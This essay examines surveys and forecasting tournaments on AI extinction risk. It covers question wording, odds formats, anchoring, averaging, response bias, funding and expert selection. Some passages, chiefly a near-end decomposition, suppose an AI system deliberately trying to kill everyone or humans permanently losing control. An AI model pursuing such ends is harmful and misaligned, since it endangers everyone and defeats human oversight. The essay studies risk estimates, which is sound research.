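An expert's answers to three questions about AI could be consistent and still produce three very different headlines. A researcher might put the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. If a survey team asks what worries her most about AI, she might say misinformation, because she sees it every week and expects it to get worse. If a journalist asks whether AI poses an existential risk, she might say no, because she thinks humanity will very probably be fine.

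| Question | Her answer | Possible headline | Result if every researcher agreed with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% | AI expert sees one-in-20 chance of human extinction | Median of 5% |
| What one thing most worries you? | Misinformation | AI expert fears fake news, not extinction | Nobody names existential risk |
| Does AI pose an existential risk? | No | AI is no threat to humanity, says expert | 100% say no |

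Suppose an AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, but names a different risk as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered as she does, their median would match the one AI Impacts found in 2023. Yet they would seem less worried about existential risk than the researchers in the UCL survey, because none of them would name it, whereas 3.4% of the UCL respondents did. A headline would misreport her views if it said that she gave extinction alone a 5% chance, that she wasn't worried about existential risk, or that she saw no threat.

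"Worry" and "concern" are hard to interpret even when researchers rate every danger on a list. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved, and note that a high rating could mean a scenario is especially likely, especially disastrous or both. The imagined researcher thinks misinformation is nearly certain and fairly bad, and that extinction is unlikely but as bad as anything can be.

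Words like "optimistic" don't translate reliably into numbers either. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). As he recalls it, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%, three times the estimate of the researcher who says no.

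### Percentages and odds

The institute found that wording had a much larger effect in an experiment on the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them about the same extinction risks as the experts and superforecasters. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts.

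The team then asked the same group a different version of the question. It showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Times lower |
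|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost six factors of ten, although the examples contained no information about AI.

The lower numbers aren't necessarily closer to the truth. When the team later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger's two explanations, that these people are bad at judging small probabilities or that they were trying to say the risk is very low. Either explanation is a reason not to take the 30 million literally.

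Humanity's survival so far can't justify such a low number either. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 per century for the past 200,000 years, humans would still have had an 82% chance of surviving to the present. Our survival is therefore compatible with a risk 1,500 times higher than 1 in 15 million, before counting newer dangers such as nuclear weapons and AI.

Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. One accurate guess proves little, but researchers can check many such guesses against death statistics. By 2024, Karger's colleagues had begun using such questions to find out which formats produce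 the most accurate forecasts of rare events.

The original experiment also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time. To separate their effects, a team could show one group the rare events and ask for a percentage, and show another group only common events, such as a die landing on five, and ask for odds.

### Whether experts would change their answers as much

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts doubts that the problem affects its own survey much. It argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5.

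This is a good reply to the suggestion that researchers have a tiny number in mind and write it down wrongly. But some may have no number in mind until someone asks, and then have to make one up using the scale in front of them. The college graduates who wrote 2% probably weren't thinking of "1 in 30 million".

AI Impacts has another, better argument against the possibility that thinking about rare events makes people cut their estimates drastically. People who have thought most about AI's social impacts have had the most time to come across such comparisons, yet their estimates are similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents'. Some of them, though, may have taken up the subject because they were already worried.

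Even if the format affected experts far less than the public, it could still change their answers a lot. If the "1 in X" version lowered the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 100, the result would be 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate.

The similar medians of AI Impacts' four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction can't settle this, because all four asked for percentages.

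Changing the wording of a question while keeping the answers in percentages has had a smaller effect. In 2023, the mean answer to AI Impacts' extinction question was 3.2 percentage points higher in the loss-of-control version than in the general version. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, when the means were 20.5% for the loss-of-control version and 15.7% for the general one. Perhaps a catastrophe is easier to imagine, and so seems more likely, when the question gives it a cause.

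### Whether participants anchored on 5%

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Critics of the 2022 tournament suspect that anchoring affected the forecasts of AI risk, because the organisers' background material listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%, and the experts' answers were not far from that.

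However, the superforecasters had the same material, and their median was below 0.5%. The critics explain this by saying that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, which may be true. But if the critics count everyone near 5% as anchored and everyone far from it as having resisted, their theory can explain any result.

The forecasts also didn't move towards 5% during the tournament. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the AI experts' median fell from 6% in their initial private forecasts to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Both groups therefore finished slightly further from 5% than they started. This is only weak evidence against anchoring, because people could have read the list before making their first forecast.

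How much the disagreement shrank in these figures depends on how one measures it. The gap between the groups halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio between their estimates fell less, from 12 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters to about eight times.

AI Impacts got a median of 5% without presenting any such list. Its 2023 invitation did link to material on its earlier surveys, but AI Impacts says that one linked page didn't mention extinction and the other mentioned it only later on. So the list can't be the only reason experts answer around 5%. The number may reflect what many of them believe, or it may just be what people tend to write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

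Anchoring could also have made some forecasts too low. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above the estimates of about 10% in the background material because they saw those as the most extreme respectable view.

Some movement towards earlier estimates would be reasonable in any case, because people who know little about a question should consider what others have concluded, provided those others reached their conclusions independently. The organisers of a future tournament could measure the effect of seeing the earlier estimates by showing them to a random half of the participants.

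### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asks others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labor". Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI, but respondents asked about full automation put it decades later.

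| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), and the others from Grace and colleagues. The gap has shrunk by almost half in two rounds, but it is still several decades.

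Nobody knows why respondents give later dates for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues point out that before answering the question about full automation, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs, especially the hardest ones to automate, may make full automation seem further away. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers will actually replace people, even though both questions are only about what will be possible.

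The 2023 answers give little support to another suggestion, that "occupations" makes people think of physical work, which is still hard for robots. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Many of these AI researchers may have been thinking of jobs like their own.

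*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual answers from 2023. Among people who estimated the chance of each outcome within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. A minister would have good reason to hurry after seeing only the 30%, but might put the matter off after seeing only the 2%. The public has mostly seen the earlier dates, because the HLMI forecast has been far more widely reported. Adamczewski's analysis combines the two questions and puts the date for a 50% chance at 2073.

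Even when the event is the same, the forecast date depends on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts gives half its respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the number of years. It gives the other half a number of years and asks for the probability. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace's team doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to get the 2047 date in the table.

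### Two outcomes under one label

AI Impacts asked about extinction and similarly severe disempowerment in one question to include every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. This is sensible if the aim is to learn how likely AI is to ruin the future, because a question about extinction alone would miss a world in which a few million people live on under machines they can never again control.

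Newspapers can easily misreport the total as the risk of extinction alone. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of the total, since some respondents commented on other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

The two outcomes can also call for different precautions. "Extinction" may make people think of an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" may make them think of companies and governments gradually handing their decisions to machines. Controls on DNA laboratories would help only with the virus. An official who hears only "a 5% risk of extinction" could spend the whole budget on the less likely problem.

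Svenska Dagbladet's poll has the same ambiguity. According to Omni, the paper put both extinction and permanent loss of control under the label "mänsklighetens undergång", roughly "the end of humanity". A reader who sees only the label may think the three Chalmers professors who answered 60–80% expect everyone to die, when the professors may consider loss of control much more likely than extinction. The simplest remedy is to ask for two numbers, one for extinction and one for permanent loss of control that people survive.

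Others object to asking the question at all. An article in Scientific American argues that framing survey questions in this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. A question can suggest an idea, though respondents who find this one absurd can answer zero. The AI Impacts data could help test the objection. In 2023, about half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction, and the other half did not. If raising a subject changes people's estimates, the two groups' estimates should differ.

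### Two averages of the same answers

Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 24.2%, so one newspaper can report that the typical expert sees a one-in-20 risk, and another that experts on average put it at nearly one in four. Also, 60% of them put the risk at 5% or more, and 60% put it at 5% or less.

The person who answered 90% contributes 18 of the 24.2 points in the mean. The mean is still the right number for a decision-maker who considers all five respondents equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-five chance that the pessimist is right is a large risk.

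Differences between very small probabilities barely affect either average. If the researcher who answered 0% had written 0.1% or 0.0001% instead, the median would still be 5% and the mean would still be about 24%, although the two answers differ by a factor of 1,000. Adamczewski discusses an alternative that responds to such differences, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For the five answers here, it gives 6.5% if the lowest is 0.1% and 1.7% if the lowest is 0.0001%.

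With this method, a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% sets the result to that figure, whatever everyone else says. The method is good only if the most extreme answers can be trusted, and the "1 in X" experiment is a reason to doubt them.

Averages of years can be even more misleading, because a date has no upper limit. When respondents in 2023 gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. AI Impacts avoids this by averaging the probabilities for each year instead of the years.

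Adamczewski recommends always showing how widely the answers vary, for instance by giving the range that contains the middle half. For the five invented researchers, that range is 1% to 25%. It was the same for the real researchers in December 2024, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

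## Who responds, and who counts as an expert

Most of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts and UCL surveys did not respond, so the results reflect only the views of those who did.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 18,459 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | – | 7,595 |
| Replied | 2,778 | 2,052 | – |
| Finished | 2,650 | – | 5,318 |
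| Counted in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% | 7.6% or 4% |

The UCL survey's response rate depends on which respondents are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey, including the 2,277 who never finished. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only people whose answers appear in the results. Counting everyone who opened the survey would raise the rate for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey to almost 18%, so its response rate was higher than UCL's on either measure.

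A 15% response rate is respectable for a large email survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), the scientific publisher IOP Publishing wrote to 30,570 researchers and heard from 348, or about 1%. A critic called "lilly", commenting under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), prefers the standard of leading medical journals, which is a response rate above 60%. Neither comparison shows whether the people who replied think like those who didn't.

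### From 7.5% to 92.5%

Of every 1,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023, 150 answered, and roughly half of those, about 75 people, gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar. Without assumptions about the 850 who didn't answer, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 850 would have answered 5% or more, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

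Rejecting the AI Impacts result for this reason means rejecting UCL's too. About 126 people in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, but more than 95,000 of those invited didn't answer that question. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Even if 70% of those invited to a survey responded, and half of them gave a probability of at least 5%, the share of all invitees who would do so could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

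But the ends of these ranges are very unlikely. The true share in 2023 could be 7.5% only if every worried researcher answered and just 8% of the others did. The table shows how smaller differences in response rates between the two groups would affect the share.

| Chance that a worried researcher answers, compared with the others | Share of all those invited who would give at least 5% |
|---|---|
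| 12 times as high | 7.5% |
| 3 times as high | 25% |
| 1.5 times as high | 40% |
| The same | 50% |
| Two thirds as high | 60% |
| A twelfth as high | 92.5% |

Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Grace's post that a factor of three is implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. He thought 1.5 was more realistic, because that is roughly the largest difference in response rates between groups such as academics and industry staff. On that basis, if 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, he thought the true share might be 30% or 50%. He also said he had little evidence for this. His figure of 1.5 is only a sensible guess, because opinions could well affect participation in an opinion survey more than a person's job does.

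A higher response rate would help, but offering people more money may not achieve it. The critic suggested inviting only 4,000 people and offering each $100 instead of $50. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people answered.

### Dietterich's refusal

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions, and told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. If many others refused for the same reason, the survey underrepresents sceptics and its estimates are too high.

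AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people can't use their views about it to decide whether to take part. The email does name the organisers and link to their earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace sent it with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning of extinction. Before reminders, 8–9% of people responded, whichever logos they saw. She says this was not a careful experiment, but a strong reaction to the logos would probably have been visible. Leaving risk out of the invitation makes no difference for someone like Dietterich, though, who looks at the questions before deciding.

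AI Impacts also points out that about 95% of respondents reached the end of the 2023 survey. If the extinction questions had annoyed many people, more should have quit partway through. But the 95% excludes 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, as someone who reacted like Dietterich might have done.

Among respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If all 492 people who left did so in protest and would have answered less than 5%, including them would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below 5%. The actual effect is probably much smaller. People who answered nothing could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third, so many of them probably left for other reasons.

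The argument based on completion rates is also weaker for the previous survey, in 2022, which only 73% of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14% that year and 9% in 2023, when nearly everyone finished. The mean could have been higher in 2022 because unconcerned people were more likely to quit the survey, but the difference could easily have another cause, and the median was 5% in both years.

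AI Impacts' best reply is that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% among people who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they had little reason to seek out a survey on the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents called those impacts a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, 53% of the other respondents did too.

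This rules out the suspicion that worried enthusiasts produced the 5%. It is weaker evidence about informed sceptics who stay away, because people who have never considered the question can't represent those who have considered it and found it silly. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it, and two of them were partly trying to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks at most something like 10% of non-respondents could have stayed away because of their opinions. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered less than 5%, the 57.8% would fall to about 53%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied.

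Dietterich's complaint is about the questions, so it would apply even if everyone had answered them. Part of it can be answered, since the extinction question doesn't tell people to assume HLMI and its medians were no lower. But Dietterich also doubts that most respondents are analyzing the risk carefully, and the fact that some had barely thought about the subject supports his doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen.

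### Who takes part less

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who did not, to see which kinds of people were less likely to respond.

| Group | Participation | Their answers | Effect of having too few of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme, for good and bad outcomes | Estimates slightly too high |
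| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | Higher risk and earlier HLMI among those who studied there | Estimates slightly too low |
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median risk as academics | Probably small |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | Almost the same | Probably small |

Women and people educated in Asia are both underrepresented among respondents, but the effects are small and roughly cancel out. Women are only about 10% of those invited. If they are 7% of respondents, and the share who put the risk at 5% or more is 20 points lower among women than among men, weighting women in proportion to invitations would lower the overall share by 0.6 points. If people educated in Asia are 46% of those invited and 39% of respondents, and the share who put the risk at 10% or more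 is seven points higher among them than among others, the same correction would raise the overall share by half a point.

In its correction for Asia, AI Impacts treats two slightly different groups as the same when it argues that the survey probably understates the risk. In the paper, the 84% refers to people in Asia, but the higher estimates come from people who took their first degree there.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people who get less email and are therefore more junior. She seems to be right, judging by the citation figures, but senior researchers' answers differ too little from junior researchers' for this to change the averages much.

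These comparisons of gender, region and citations cannot show whether people who answered the survey hold different opinions from similar people who did not. For example, a sceptical professor in Toronto might delete the email, while a worried one of the same gender and with a similar citation count fills in the survey.

A change in who replies can also look like a change in opinion. Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 46.5% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more in 2023 and 51% did in 2024, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If worried and unworried researchers had been equally likely to answer in 2023, but 11% of the worried ones and 9.2% of the others had answered in 2024, that difference alone would have produced the whole increase.

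Forecasting panels take much more time than a survey, and some participants drop out. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Perhaps the experts who stayed cared most about existential risk, or perhaps they had more free time. Dropout can also change the median even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts begin at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20% and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%. The AI experts' median in the tournament fell by the same amount, and some of that fall could reflect dropout, unless both figures cover the same people.

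### Who pays for the survey

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers told Scientific American that such backers may have influenced how the survey frames existential risk.

AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. Grace also told Scientific American that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

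This is a good defence against the charge of rigging the answers, especially since the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published its questions and anonymised data. But funders can influence a survey without anyone being dishonest, because they choose which projects to pay for. A foundation worried about extinction will tend to fund people who want to ask about it. The remedy is for people with other interests to run surveys too, as the UCL team did.

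### Which experts

Even if everyone responds, a survey covers only the people it invites. AI Impacts counts as an expert anyone with a recent paper at one of six venues. Mitchell objects that this leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. This is a good way to find out what governments will hear, but influential people are not always knowledgeable.

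Choosing whom to count as an expert is difficult because the risk depends on several subjects. One route to extinction is an AI deliberately killing everyone. Someone might estimate an 80% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives, a 30% chance that it then tries to kill everyone, a 20% chance that it has a workable method, and a 50% chance that governments and companies fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give 2.4%. The first number is a matter for AI researchers, the second for people who study how AI systems acquire goals, the third for specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, and the last for people who understand politics. If a virologist persuades you that the 20% should be 5%, the total falls to 0.6%, regardless of what machine learning researchers think.

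Published AI researchers know the technology and were not chosen for their views on extinction. But they may know little about the non-technical side of the question, as Grace and colleagues note. Their answers are most useful for testing the claim that only outsiders worry. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%.

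Staff at the leading AI companies can see what is coming before anyone else. Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying the potential power of what they are building, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, staff at these companies know things that professors don't. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' 2024 sample probably has too few such staff. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, also had too few industry researchers relative to their influence.

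Adding company staff would probably not change the AI Impacts median. If they made up a tenth of the 2024 sample and all put the risk at 10% or more, the share of respondents doing so would rise from 51% to 56%, and the median would most likely still be 10%. So their absence matters mainly to someone who thinks their judgment should count for more than other people's. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that we should be sceptical of anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. They also cite earlier research showing that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. An insider who says 10% may be expressing that uncertainty.

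Safety researchers are best qualified to judge whether an AI would develop dangerous goals, because they have read the arguments and run the experiments. But many chose the work because they were already worried. This self-selection is a bigger problem than it is in seismology, where researchers can check their theories against many earthquakes.

Superforecasters are practised at turning vague evidence into probabilities, at least on short-term questions. Specialists in pathogens, weapons or government know most about whether a plan to kill everyone could work and whether anyone would stop it. The experts in the 2022 tournament included such specialists, but many were people already close to the subject of existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the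 previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

Dietterich would rather fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit than collect more guesses. Each specialist could then work on the part of the problem they understand, but people from different fields would still need to work together. A virologist can't say how hard it would be for an AI to start a pandemic until someone else explains what the AI can do.
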